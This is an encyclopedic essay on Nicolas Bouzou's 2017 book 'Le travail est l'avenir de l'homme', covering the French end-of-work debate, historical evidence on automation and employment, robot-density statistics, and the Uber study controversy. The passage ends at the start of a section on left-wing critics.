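# Nicolas Bouzou's "Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme" and the end-of-work thesis

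## The end-of-work debate in France and the book of September 2017

Nicolas Bouzou's *Le travail est l'avenir de l'homme* ("Work is the future of man") is a 208-page essay on whether robots and artificial intelligence will leave people without jobs. Bouzou, a French economist, argues that machines change jobs without abolishing work, and he attributes France's mass unemployment to its labour-market rules and training system. Éditions de l'Observatoire published the essay on 6 September 2017, four months after Emmanuel Macron was elected president and during a dispute over reform of the labour code.

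Bouzou, born in 1976, founded the economic consultancy Asterès in 2006. Its clients include local authorities, large companies and governments, according to FCE France's *Nicolas Bouzou*. He also writes a column for the weekly L'Express and comments on economic news for Radio Classique and BFM TV, according to IEDM's *Nicolas Bouzou*, his author page at a free-market institute in Montreal. He is a liberal in the French sense, favouring lower public spending, fewer civil servants and lighter taxes on business and wealth. His 2016 book, *L'innovation sauvera le monde* ("Innovation will save the world"), reflects his outlook on technology.

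### The thesis Bouzou opposes

The end-of-work thesis holds that machines will permanently leave too little paid work for most people. It goes further than predicting technological unemployment, which arises when machines replace workers faster than new jobs appear and may be temporary. John Maynard Keynes, who made the term famous in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected that after a century of growth people would work perhaps fifteen hours a week and face the problem of how to fill their free time.

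Wassily Leontief was gloomier. According to the French economics-teaching site Melchior, he predicted in 1983 that workers would lose their central economic role to computers and robots, as horses had lost theirs to the combustion engine in a fairly short time. Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) then gave the thesis its name and brought it to a wide public. In *Un revenu universel peut-il libérer la société du travail ?*, David Cayla wrote that Rifkin's prophecy seemed to be gaining ground with the automation of complex tasks and the rise of Uber.

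The comparison with horses holds only if people, like horses, have nothing else to offer. When a machine takes over a task that people did, demand for labour falls, which economists call the displacement effect. When cheaper production leads customers to buy more of the same good, or to spend what they save on other goods, demand for labour rises (the productivity effect). Technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines (the new-task effect), or make workers more productive instead of replacing them (complementarity). The end-of-work thesis holds only if displacement permanently exceeds these other effects combined. An article from the Spanish business school IESE illustrates the productivity effect with French data: of two otherwise identical firms, the one that automated went on to employ more people, because a cheaper or better product won it more sales. Some of those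 sales probably came from competitors, so the result does not show how automation affects employment overall.

In 2013, two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation within a decade or two. This figure did more than any other to revive the end-of-work thesis. With the help of machine-learning specialists, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels to score 702 occupations. The scores were based on how much each occupation required perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence, all of which machines then handled badly. The 47% was an estimate of technical possibility, but many readers took it for a forecast of job losses. Olivier Ezratty, a French technology consultant, complained in 2018 that such work scored whole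 occupations without separating their tasks, and that five years on the predicted changes were far from having happened. He allowed that the estimate might prove right over 25 or 30 years. A later French Sénat report called the effect of automation on the number of jobs undeniable but incalculable.

In France the thesis attracted philosophers and sociologists more than economists. According to the summary in Vanhaele (2017), *Analyse de l'influence des nouvelles technologies pour l'emploi / le travail*, Bernard Stiegler argued in a 2015 book that wage employment was going to vanish and that society should revalue "work" in its place. In an interview on the site of Stiegler's institute, IRI (2013), the prediction is that salaried jobs would survive but become minor within twenty years. When the interviewer objects that earlier automation had transformed employment without eliminating it, the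 reply is that the machines in Chaplin's *Modern Times* still needed people, whereas robots and algorithms would do many tasks without them. Raphaël Liogier's *Sans emploi* ("Without employment") followed in 2016. In *Réinventer le travail sans l'emploi*, the essayist Ariel Kyrou (2017) argued that digital technology forces a new conception of work. The job-loss estimates in that pamphlet range from 10% to 50%, which suggests how uncertain such forecasts were.

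Stiegler and Kyrou both forecast the end of employment, but neither wanted work to end. André Gorz, the philosopher of political ecology who died in 2007, had carefully distinguished the two. He held that work in the anthropological sense, the shaping and upkeep of the world people live in, would last as long as humanity did. But in a passage quoted by the OFCE, an economic research institute in Paris, he wrote that production was paying out a shrinking volume of wages to a shrinking number of workers. Critics of the end-of-work thesis can use the same distinction. In an interview with the Belgian association PAC, the sociologist Juan Sebastian Carbonell objects to the phrase "technological unemployment" because it confuses employment with work. He says that work consists of many tasks and that machines take over only some of them.

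### Universal income and the robot tax in the 2017 campaign

The end-of-work thesis leads readily to two policies, a universal income and a robot tax. If most people no longer earn wages, the state needs another way to distribute income, and a regular, unconditional payment to everyone is the obvious candidate. If robots replace employees, the payroll contributions that fund much of French social insurance shrink, and taxing robots could make up the loss. Benoît Hamon, who won the Socialist primary in January 2017, campaigned on both policies and spoke of work becoming scarce. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax that February. Hamon won 6.4% of the vote in the first round of the presidential election, but by then the argument had spread well beyond his voters.

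Kyrou and Moulier Boutang (2017), both editors of the review *Multitudes*, trace its prominence to an appeal in *Le Monde* for a "credible and bold" universal income. Ten researchers had signed it, including the sociologist Dominique Méda and the economist Thomas Piketty. Kyrou and Moulier Boutang wanted to go beyond the appeal's income top-up to an unconditional payment that was high enough to live on and would give work a new meaning.

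The debate did not split neatly between left and right. Cayla counts both left-wing intellectuals and liberals among the supporters of a universal income, and some of the sharpest attacks on the end-of-work thesis came from the left. Harribey (2017), in *La théorie du sans emploi*, treated Liogier's book as a step towards neoliberal sociology and wrote of a digital revolution that "supposedly" brings the end of work. LCR-La Gauche's *Le monde merveilleux du revenu universel* granted for the sake of argument that half of all jobs might be automated within two decades, but denied that a universal income followed, arguing that if robots do part of the work, everyone's hours can fall instead. Eydoux called the end of employment a myth, along with the opposite idea that benefits discourage people from working.

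That last group of arguments matters for Bouzou because it shows that one can want a universal income without believing that jobs are running out. Gaspard Koenig, the founder of the liberal think tank GenerationLibre, wanted a universal income, but in a foreword to Artus's *Schumpeter et les robots* (2017) he predicted that robots would reshape employment without threatening human activity. He also named Bouzou and the economist Philippe Aghion among the thinkers who show why one should remain a follower of Joseph Schumpeter.

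### The argument of the book

The publisher's description gives the argument in its boldest form. The fullest account is by a Swiss reviewer, Nicolas Jutzet (2018), in *A full employment society is essential*. Jutzet is a liberal who agrees with Bouzou and does not clearly separate summary from opinion, so some points in the review may be more Jutzet's than Bouzou's.

Bouzou begins with the point that fear of the end of work, in the publisher's words, resurfaces in every period of economic change. Jutzet reports that he traces the story back to the emperor Tiberius, who suppressed the invention of unbreakable glass. A long run of false alarms is a reason to distrust the next one, but it does not prove the next one false, since those who raise the alarm say that the machines are now of a different kind. This is the reply given in the IRI interview.

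According to the publisher, new technologies cause no unemployment anywhere in the world today and are instead a "fantastic" source of jobs. Jutzet supports this with world unemployment figures and with robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 employees, which is highest where unemployment is lowest. Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book, because if an economy renews itself by destroying jobs, technology will put at least some people out of work for a time. The claim is plausible only if it means that technology had not raised the total number of people out of work by 2017.

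Bouzou's reason for this is creative destruction, Schumpeter's term for growth in which new products and firms displace old ones, along with their jobs. Jutzet's review highlights the idea that the new grows up beside the old and competes with it until the old dies. It also highlights the political consequence: "Putting the brakes on job destruction also puts the brakes on job creation." Jutzet appeals to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Jutzet suggests that these people would accept progress because it benefits humanity as a whole. They may, but Rawls's choosers care most about whoever ends up worst off. They would want to know what happens to the weaver or the taxi driver before agreeing, so the argument supports generous insurance for the losers at least as well as it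 supports letting the old jobs go.

Jutzet sees resistance to Uber and Airbnb as a repeat of nineteenth-century machine-breaking. According to Jutzet, Bouzou's book cites a study that found Airbnb complements established hotels more than it replaces them. *The Guardian* reported in July 2022 that Uber had paid Bouzou 10,000 euros for a report supporting its expansion in France.

In Jutzet's account, Bouzou argues that people keep an advantage over weak AI, meaning AI built for particular tasks, without general human-level intelligence, in artistic creation and in work that needs strong social interaction. A program can beat the best players at extremely complex games but has trouble thinking up a joke. People also keep an advantage in jobs that need good coordination of the senses and the body.

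This last advantage rests on Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. According to the Spanish review Telos, Moravec and colleagues observed in the 1980s that the intellectual abilities people find impressive are relatively easy to reproduce in a machine, while perception and movement, which people manage without thinking, are very hard. Moravec's explanation was that seeing, grasping and walking are the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, while abstract reasoning is a recent addition. The paradox implies that cleaners and nursing assistants are better protected from automation than accountants, so the jobs that survive longest may not be the best paid.

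Bouzou's list is almost the same as Frey and Osborne's three obstacles to automation, which were manipulation, creativity and social intelligence. They reached their figure of 47% by modelling how many jobs needed little of any of the three. The two sides in 2017 agreed fairly closely on what machines could not do, but disagreed about whether enough new jobs of that sort would appear. Bouzou thought they would, above all in health and in care more generally. Jutzet calls these strengths "comparative advantages", a term from trade theory that is broader than Bouzou needs. A country has a comparative advantage in whatever it does least badly, even if its partner is better at everything. By the same reasoning, people would still have something to do if machines outperformed them at everything, though with no guarantee of a decent wage. Bouzou lists only things that people did better than machines,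 so his list depends on the state of the technology in 2017.

The publisher's description calls the labour market and the training system, rather than technology, the "sole culprits" for France's unemployment rate, which was above 9% that year, and calls for the courage to reform both in depth. Macron's government had presented its labour-code ordinances on 31 August, a week before the book was published. Bouzou approved of them on condition that they came with a very large effort in vocational training, since there was no point in freeing firms to create jobs that nobody had the skills to fill. According to Jutzet, the programme excludes a tax on robots, closed borders and a universal income "supposed to endorse the end of work". It would have lawmakers extend the platforms' flexibility to the older firms that compete with them instead of restricting the platforms.

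The weak point of this diagnosis is the word "sole". Aghion, Antonin and Bunel studied French local labour markets between 1994 and 2014 and found that robots reduced employment, especially among less educated workers. They inferred that poor labour-market and education policies limit automation's potential benefits for jobs. The study supports Bouzou's remedy but contradicts the idea that machines played no part in the problem.

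Jutzet defends the book but accepts that automation will take over some jobs wholly or in part, that some sectors may go through temporary technological unemployment, and that the Uber and Airbnb models have faults. The publisher's promise of jobs depends on reforms that France had been putting off for years.

### Whether a life without work would be a good one

Bouzou's second claim does not depend on the first. In Jutzet's summary, the end of work is "neither enviable nor conceivable". The publisher warns of societies that turn into colonies of penniless and unhappy human slaves, and adds that people will remain masters of the world as long as they work. In the conclusion, which Jutzet quotes at length, Bouzou dreams of workers who do not want to retire, who dislike Sunday because it passes too slowly, and who work themselves to death "because work keeps death at bay".

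Others reached a similar view more calmly. Touraine (1999), in *Nous entrons dans une civilisation du travail*, resisted the idea of the end of work mainly because it set a society of work against a society of free time. According to a recent paper from the business school ESCP, work structures time and supports people's identity and dignity, so a universal income would not calm the fear of losing work. Jean-Baptiste de Foucauld, in a debate in La Fabrique de l'industrie's *Vers un revenu inconditionnel ?* (2019), predicted that the quarrel over such an income would "pollute" politics for decades and distract from the fight against unemployment.

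The opposing tradition is much older. In a passage of the *Politics* reproduced on Éduscol, the French education ministry's site, Aristotle held that work and leisure are both necessary but that leisure is preferable and more truly an end. In his view, busy people are always working towards something they don't yet have, while happiness belongs to those at leisure. Paul Lafargue's *Le Droit à la paresse* ("The Right to Be Lazy") made a related case against factory work in 1880. Among the modern advocates whom the OFCE cites, Baptiste Mylondo defends an unconditional income as a bonus for working less, which might eventually spread employment more widely. Vanderborght, in *Surfer plutôt que travailler ?*, responds to the charge that such an income rewards idleness. The defence is liberal and egalitarian, and does not depend on forecasts about robots. It holds that the state should not favour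 the worker's idea of a good life over the surfer's.

Surveys of what people want from their jobs partly support both sides. According to Méda (2016), Europeans expect work to let them be useful and, above all, to fulfil and express themselves, which is close to Bouzou's dream. Many do not find this in their jobs, which Méda blames on more intense work and a management style based on individual incentives and appraisals, amid rising unemployment. Méda's list of causes also includes some of what Bouzou prescribes, particularly more flexibility.

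The disagreement is partly about what counts as work. The workers in Bouzou's closing dream may be "salaried or not", and if unpaid activity counts as work, his position is much closer to that of Gorz and Stiegler, who also wanted people to go on making and tending things. They still disagree about whether people can keep purpose and standing when their income no longer comes from a job. The British economist Daniel Susskind, who forecasts a world without enough work, doubts that it would be good news. In Zaizoune's *Nous devrons réfléchir sérieusement aux loisirs* (2023), an interview for *Le Figaro*, Susskind asks how people would then earn a living and find meaning in it, and favours a conditional basic income.

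## The technology waves the book relies on, from looms to industrial robots

Bouzou relies heavily on past experience to argue that work will survive. People have feared machines since antiquity, yet more people have paid work now than ever before. His evidence varies widely in quality. In Jutzet's account, it ranges from a Roman emperor to nineteenth-century machine-breakers to recent figures on unemployment and robots.

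### Tiberius, the Luddites and the canuts

Bouzou's oldest example is the story of unbreakable glass, set in the reign of Tiberius (14 to 37 AD). A craftsman throws a glass cup to the ground in front of the emperor and it does not break. Tiberius suppresses the invention after hearing that nobody else knows how to make it.

The chemist Eggert (1995), in *Ancient Aluminum Flexible Glass?*, examined the Roman texts that tell the story of flexible glass. In Petronius's comic novel, a boastful host named Trimalchio explains that Caesar beheaded the inventor because otherwise "we should treat gold like dirt". Pliny the Elder says only that the workshop was destroyed to protect the value of copper, silver and gold, and adds that the story was better known than authenticated. Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, written some two centuries after the supposed event, describes an architect whom Tiberius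 had exiled out of envy. The man drops a goblet and mends it with his hands, hoping for a pardon, but Tiberius has him killed. Later writers proposed that the material was really aluminium, toughened glass or silver chloride. Eggert found no good evidence for any of these and concluded that it was just a good story, like the modern one about a company that buys the patent for an everlasting razor blade to keep the blade off the market.

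The story would be a poor example even if it were true, because nobody in any of these versions worries about jobs. In a better example, from Suetonius, the emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer who had found a cheap way to move heavy columns, but declined to use the method, saying that he had to feed the common people. Saint-Paul (2017), in *Robots*, retells a story from Marx about a sixteenth-century mayor of Danzig who had an inventor secretly strangled for building a loom that wove up to six pieces at once. According to Marx's source, the mayor feared that the loom would throw workers onto the street, but the murder of the inventor makes the story look suspiciously like the first Roman one.

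Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, bands of English textile workers, broke machines, mostly at night, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence. Their motives varied by trade. The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire had worked on frames for generations, and attacked employers who used them to make shoddy goods or paid less than the customary rate. The Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, attacked shearing frames that did replace them. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". François Jarrige's history of machine-breaking takes a similar view. According to Perez's *Les machines en procès* (2010), Jarrige rejects the idea that the riots were a backward refusal of modernity and sees them as a defence of autonomy at work.

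Some of the fear was justified. In Bolton in 1826, the year of the Lancashire riots against the power loom, 1,500 of the town's 6,000 handloom weavers had no work and another 1,500 had only half their usual amount. A weaver could earn six shillings a day in 1792 but less than that in a week by 1826.

The canuts, the silk weavers of Lyon, fit Bouzou's story least well. Their revolt of November 1831 was about pay, although Jutzet writes that they were "horrified by the arrival of machines" and decided to destroy them. According to *Les insurrections des canuts* (2020), from Lyon's history museum, the Musée Gadagne, orders for silk had fallen and wages with them, so the weavers obtained a tariff of minimum rates through the prefect. When 104 of the merchants who commissioned their cloth refused to apply it, the weavers rose and took the city in fighting that left about 600 casualties. The army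 restored order in December, and the tariff no longer applied. A second revolt followed in 1834, when the trade was booming and the merchants wanted to cut wages.

The Jacquard loom, which used punched cards to control the pattern, spread through Lyon in the 1820s and improved the weavers' condition, as Frobert (2007) writes in *Le centenaire de l'insurrection de 1831 et les intellectuels lyonnais*. The closest event to what Jutzet describes came in February 1848, when the Voraces, an armed society of republican weavers, ransacked textile workshops during a revolution.

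Frobert (2010), in *Machines et machinations*, follows a debate about machines in the canuts' newspaper in the autumn of 1832. It was between Anselme Pétetin, a republican journalist, and Joseph Bouvery, who had chaired the master weavers' assembly during the tariff talks. Pétetin asked readers to imagine a single machine that did all of France's industrial work and left no manual work for people. He thought that a good republican government could share out the product, and that finding work for people displaced along the way was a minor problem. Bouvery did not want to stop the machines either, but he objected that people were already suffering, that nobody could be sure things would turn out well, and that progress left to itself seemed to bring more inequality. He proposed a progressive tax, a legal minimum wage and public workshops to employ people displaced by innovation.

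Bouzou is right that the fear is old. But the leader of the canuts was asking who would bear the losses from progress, and his question proved reasonable in the decades that followed.

### Why employment recovered, and how long wages took

The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. He argues that the new technology of the Industrial Revolution raised the demand for capital, so most of the gains went to profits until investment caught up. Gregory Clark's estimates show wages rising sooner, so the length of the pause is disputed. On Allen's figures, though, someone who started work in 1790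 could have spent a whole working life before wages began to catch up with output.

The same thing has happened since, in milder form, in the United States. According to Saint-Paul, the hourly wage of the least educated workers there fell by 20% between 1979 and 1995, wiping out all their gains since 1963. He notes that most economists attribute the widening pay gap between these workers and educated ones to automation and information technology. Unemployment figures do not include such losses, since a worker whose pay falls still has a job.

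Employment itself did recover, and the usual explanation is that the productivity and new-task effects outweighed the displacement effect. The productivity effect depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%.

Suppose that a new loom doubles the cloth each weaver makes, and that competition halves the price. If the price elasticity of demand, *e*, is constant, sales are multiplied by 2^*e*. Each metre now takes half as much labour, so employment is multiplied by 2^*e* / 2, or 2^(*e* − 1). With *e* = 1.5, a trade of 100 weavers grows to about 141. With *e* = 0.5, it shrinks to about 71. With *e* = 1, the extra sales offset the labour saved, and employment stays at 100.

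Total spending on cloth changes by the same factor, because the price has halved while sales have risen by a factor of 2^*e*. When *e* is 0.5, customers spend 29% less on cloth and have that money left for other things. Jobs reappear in the businesses that supply those things, though often in another town and for people with other skills.

Automation has both added and cut jobs in the textile industry. The economist James Bessen found that machines eliminated about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in nineteenth-century America, yet the number of weavers rose, because most people owned very few clothes and bought many more when the price fell. By the middle of the twentieth century they had enough, and further productivity gains cut jobs. Multitudes' *Réinventer le travail sans emploi* (2017) leaves out this effect of price on demand when it argues that if ten people lose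 30% of their tasks, the firm will obviously reorganise around seven. That is true if the firm sells no more than before, but if the lower cost lets it sell 43% more, it needs all ten.

The new-task effect is harder to calculate but probably matters more over a century. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 worked in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Shorter hours were also part of the adjustment. Saint-Paul points out that people chose to work less as they grew richer, and he considers this the only sense in which work has declined since the Industrial Revolution.

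None of this makes recovery automatic. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Over the next thirty years, the reduction from automation grew to 0.70% a year and the increase from new tasks fell to 0.35%. An essay from the EIB, the European Union's investment bank, says that American productivity booms have always come with falling unemployment. That may well be true, but strong demand raises both productivity and hiring, so the pattern does not show that one caused the other.

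### What the unemployment and robot figures can show

For the recent past, Jutzet relies on the International Labour Organization (ILO). World unemployment was 6.4% in 2000 and 5.8% in 2016, while the labour force grew from 2.8 to 3.4 billion. These figures imply that the number of people in work rose by nearly 600 million and that the number of unemployed rose from about 179 to 197 million.

The ILO models the rate for countries without regular surveys and revises the whole series as new data arrive, so a difference of 0.6 points is not very reliable. Its later estimates do point the same way, with a rate of about 5% in 2024. A bigger problem is that the ILO counts anyone who worked at least one hour in the survey week as employed, and few people in countries without unemployment benefits can afford not to work. Most of the world's workers also lived in places with hardly any robots. The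 figures are good evidence against the idea that work was already disappearing by 2016, but we can't learn much from them about the effects of robots.

Bouzou's other statistic, the low unemployment of countries with high robot density, deals with robots directly. Jutzet gives the density per 10,000 inhabitants, but the International Federation of Robotics, where such rankings come from, counts robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. On that measure the world average was 74 in 2016, according to ITIF's *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?* (2018). Here are the federation's densities for nine countries, with their unemployment rates in the same year:

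| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2016 | Unemployment, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 631 | 3.7% |
| Germany | 309 | 4.1% |
| Japan | 303 | 3.1% |
| United States | 189 | 4.9% |
| Italy | 185 | 11.7% |
| Spain | 160 | 19.6% |
| France | 132 | 10.1% |
| Czech Republic | 101 | 4.0% |
| United Kingdom | 71 | 4.8% |

The claim holds for the top three but not for the countries below them. Spain had more than twice Britain's robot density and four times its unemployment. Italy and the United States had almost the same density, but Italy's unemployment rate was more than double the American one. Spain's unemployment had soared because a building boom collapsed in 2008, not because of its robots. The comparison shows that other things affect unemployment far more than robot density does.

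Japan's history supports the same point. In 1995 the country had 500,000 of the world's 700,000 industrial robots, according to the IMF (2018). Its unemployment rate rose from about 3% to over 5% over the next seven years as the economy stagnated, but had fallen back to 3% by 2016.

Where robots and full employment go together, full employment may be the cause rather than the result. Employers who cannot find workers, or have to pay them well, have more reason to buy machines. ITIF adjusts its ranking for wages for this reason, and on the adjusted measure Europe and the United States lag well behind the leading Asian countries. Ageing can produce both full employment and automation, since it leaves fewer people looking for factory jobs and pushes firms to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries.

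Changes within a country are a slightly better test than a ranking. South Korea went from 631 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees to 1,012 in 2022, the latter figure from Echo du Mardi's *Les pays les plus robotisés de la planète* (2024), and its unemployment rate fell to about 3%. UP' Magazine's *Robotisation is intensifying worldwide* reports that China's density rose from 25 in 2013 to 68 in 2016. It then reached 392 in 2022, without mass unemployment. A country can evidently install robots very fast and keep its people in work, but finding out whether it would have had more jobs without them requires a comparison group.

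### What robots did to jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the effect of industrial robots by dividing the United States into 722 local labour markets and following them from 1990 to 2007. Robots had spread quickly in some industries, above all car-making, and slowly in others, so an area's exposure depended on which industries it already had. To avoid mistaking an American slump or boom for the effect of robots, they predicted adoption from the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In the published version of their paper, this amounts to about 3.3 jobs lost nationally for each robot and roughly 400,000 jobs in all, a small loss for an economy of that size.

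Aghion and colleagues applied the method to French employment zones and found that each additional robot eliminated ten jobs between 1994 and 2014, compared with 6.2 in an early version of the American study. This is the most awkward finding for Bouzou because it concerns his own country in the years he was writing about.

Germany had far more robots per worker than either country, but Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, using a similar design for the same twenty years, found no effect on total employment there. Each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, about 275,000 in total, and new service jobs offset the loss. Factories mostly kept their existing staff, often in new roles, and reduced jobs by hiring fewer young workers.

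The French results turn positive at the level of individual plants. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel, with Xavier Jaravel, followed French manufacturers from 1994 to 2015 and compared plants that invested heavily in automation with similar plants that had not yet done so. A 10% increase in automation raised employment by about 2.8% and sales by 3.7%, and unskilled industrial workers gained too. Across whole industries, however, the gain appeared only where firms faced international competition, which suggests that some of the jobs came from factories abroad.

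Later work has largely reconciled these findings. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo studied 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The buyers took on more staff, but their competitors shrank, and employment across the industry fell overall. In Japan, Daisuke Adachi and colleagues used differences in the price of various kinds of robot since 1978 and found that cheaper robots raised employment, both in the industries that bought them and in the surrounding areas. Japanese and German manufacturers exported much of what their robots made, so the productivity effect could raise their sales abroad as well as at home. A country that automates late may find that those customers already buy from its competitors. This supports Bouzou's advice to adopt the machines quickly, but not the publisher's claim that they cause no unemployment anywhere.

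### Whether past recoveries predict the next one

All these recoveries depended on displaced workers having other jobs to move to. Saint-Paul, who presented his paper six months before Bouzou's book came out, accepts that predictions of the end of work have always failed. But he argues that the reason they failed would no longer apply if robots could do every task, including any new ones.

His argument is about wages more than jobs. If a robot costs €200 a month to finance and maintain, and does everything a full-time worker does, no employer will pay the worker more than €200. If an improved robot can do the work of two people at the same cost, the wage falls to €100. In the past, a growing company such as Amazon had to compete for staff, which pushed wages up and passed some of the gains from investment on to workers. Once robots can do the work, it can buy more of them instead. Everyone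 might still have a job in this economy, and the unemployment rate that Bouzou relies on could be very low even as wages fell.

The argument depends on the word "every". Saint-Paul argued in 2017 that machines had kept beating predictions, citing a 2004 race for driverless vehicles across 200 kilometres of desert, in which the best managed eight, and Google's cars, which were driving on Californian motorways six years later. A firm can also change the task to suit the machine. Amazon's warehouse robots could not pick one item off a shelf, so Amazon had them carry the entire shelf to a human packer. This weakens Bouzou's appeal to human dexterity, because a robot does not have to match a person's hands if the job can be redesigned.

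There are two good replies. First, customers may want some services from a person, whatever a machine can do, and Bouzou's faith in care work fits this reply. Second, the wage stays at €200 only if firms can keep building robots at the same cost. If robots need scarce energy or materials, their price will rise as firms buy more of them, and so will the worker's wage. Saint-Paul himself adds that workers with savings would gain from the higher return on capital.

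Daniel Susskind reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that machines can do everything. Deubel, in *Un monde sans travail*, a reading note on Susskind's book, explains that technology has so far helped workers in three ways: it made them more productive, enlarged the economy, and changed what the economy produced. Susskind expects machines to take over more and more tasks. The economy would keep growing and changing, but the extra demand would increasingly be for the work of machines. He thinks economists underestimated this because they assumed that computers had to follow rules written by people, whereas machines now learn their own.

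He borrows Wassily Leontief's comparison with horses, whose history is more troubling for Bouzou than it first appears. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee have pointed out that horses did very well in the early industrial age. Although railways replaced the stagecoach, the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, because a larger economy had more for them to pull. An observer in 1900 could have cited sixty years of false alarms about horses being replaced. But by 1912 New York had more cars than horses, and by 1960 only three million of the animals were left in the country.

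Brynjolfsson and McAfee do not think that people must follow horses out of work. Horses could offer only muscle power, while people can own the machines, vote to tax them, and prefer one another's company. This preference for human company supports Bouzou's view that work will continue. Owning and taxing the machines would protect people's incomes even if work did not continue, but both depend on politics. In three of Saint-Paul's scenarios, the owners of robots support everyone else through taxes, political patronage or well-paid jobs with little to do. Pétetin had trusted a republican government to divide the product of his universal machine, and Bouvery answered that this was easy to say and harder to do. Saint-Paul gives a modern reason why it is hard, which is that owners who no longer need a local workforce can move their factories to wherever the tax is lowest.

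## How the book was received in French, 2017 to 2022

Jutzet reviewed the book for the Swiss magazine *Le Regard Libre* in June 2018 and did not discuss who would own the machines. He co-founded Liber-thé, a liberal media project, and is vice-director of Switzerland's Institut libéral. Reviews of the book are scarce, and his is the only one that is easy to find. A single article by a political ally does not show how French-speaking readers in general received the book.

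Jutzet disputes nothing in the book. He praises Bouzou for combining economics, history and philosophy, and thinks the book's closing dream of people who never want to retire sums up "perfectly" what should motivate everyone. He is harsher than the publisher about those who believe in the end of work. They do so "out of convenience or ignorance", he writes, and politicians who encourage them lack the courage to explain unpopular reforms.

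Bouzou's brief objection to a basic income is that it would mean accepting an end of work that no real figures support. This objection works against Hamon but not against Koenig or Vanderborght, whose arguments never relied on work running out.

Jutzet spends longer on Uber and Airbnb, where he is plainly making his own argument. Before the app, he says, tourists were at the mercy of dishonest cab drivers, and locals got inflated bills that they could not pay by card. He says Uber offered a safe and transparent service that people liked for more than its price. He considers it common sense to rent out a flat or a car when the owner isn't using it, and he calls the left's opposition to these services "historical nonsense". Nearly all of the benefits he describes go to the customer or the owner, and he says little about the drivers.

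### The study for Uber

The Uber Files, 124,000 internal company documents from 2013 to 2017, began to emerge on 10 July 2022 and revealed that Uber had paid Bouzou. French deputies questioned him under oath on 6 April 2023. He gives his side at length in the hearing transcript, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files* (2023).

In 2015, Uber asked Bouzou's firm, Asterès, to analyze ride-hailing platforms with an emphasis on creative destruction. Asterès charged 10,000 euros before tax and published the study in January 2016 as *Uber – Une innovation au service de la croissance* ("Uber: an innovation in the service of growth"). The preamble named Uber France as the client and funder and acknowledged the use of its data. The leaked documents showed how such studies fitted into Uber's lobbying.

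Bouzou told the deputies that the contract guaranteed no particular result, and that several of the study's proposals went against Uber's interests. Asterès had called for Uber to stop avoiding tax, for drivers on its cheap UberPop service to pay social contributions, and for taxis to keep their monopoly on picking up passengers in the street. Bouzou added that, as a liberal, he had personally strongly favoured opening the market.

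Mark MacGann, the former Uber lobbyist who leaked the files, had told the commission that Uber carefully chose which data to give the economists so that their results matched what it had ordered. Bouzou answered that the study used only a few company figures, such as the number of drivers, and that a firm would be suicidal to hand over false ones. That is a good reply to a charge of forgery, but MacGann was alleging selective disclosure, and a company can mislead people with true figures. Augustin Landier, an economist who had co-written a separate study for Uber for 100,000 euros, found MacGann's accusation too vague to answer. Bouzou offered to discuss and correct any factual errors.

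The commission's rapporteur, Danielle Simonnet, suggested that Uber had picked Bouzou partly because he already agreed with its model, in which case it may not have needed to influence him. She also asked about a breakfast in Geneva with Swiss parliamentarians. Bouzou confirmed that he had presented the study to them, as his contract allowed, and denied that this was lobbying.

Uber's payment to Bouzou's firm matters for what he writes about platforms. His book came out twenty months after the study and applies the same idea, creative destruction, to the same kind of company, so readers should keep the payment in mind when they read those pages. The payment doesn't affect the evidence on automation. Uber played no part in the ILO's unemployment series or the robotics federation's counts, and the studies by Acemoglu, Aghion and their colleagues don't depend on Bouzou's work.

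Bouzou's testimony also complicates the idea that the new destroys the old, which Jutzet had applied to taxis. Bouzou told the deputies that the number of taxis in France had, if anything, risen since the platforms arrived. Nicolas Louvet, the head of a transport research firm, said at the same hearing that taxis had improved while ride-hailing had got worse, and that many customers had gone back to taxis. This is a decent argument for competition, but it doesn't illustrate creative destruction well. The number of taxis also doesn't show how their drivers were doing, because the French authorities limit taxi licences.

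Asterès returned to the subject in *L'impact socio-économique d'Uber* (January 2022). It estimated that Uber's ride-hailing business brought 870 million euros of extra revenue to passenger transport and supported 25,000 jobs, but that some passengers spent 340 million euros less on other things as a result. According to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium behind the Uber Files, the parliamentary inquiry found that Uber had not kept its promises to create jobs in France. Both findings could be right, since a company can create many jobs but fewer than it promised. The job total also leaves out drivers' pay and working hours.

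### Rejecting the end of work from the left

Several French writers shared Bouzou's view that work was not about to disappear, but cared much more about what kind of work people would do. They were not replying to him. Harribey's attack on Liogier, for example, appeared in February 2017, before Bouzou's book.

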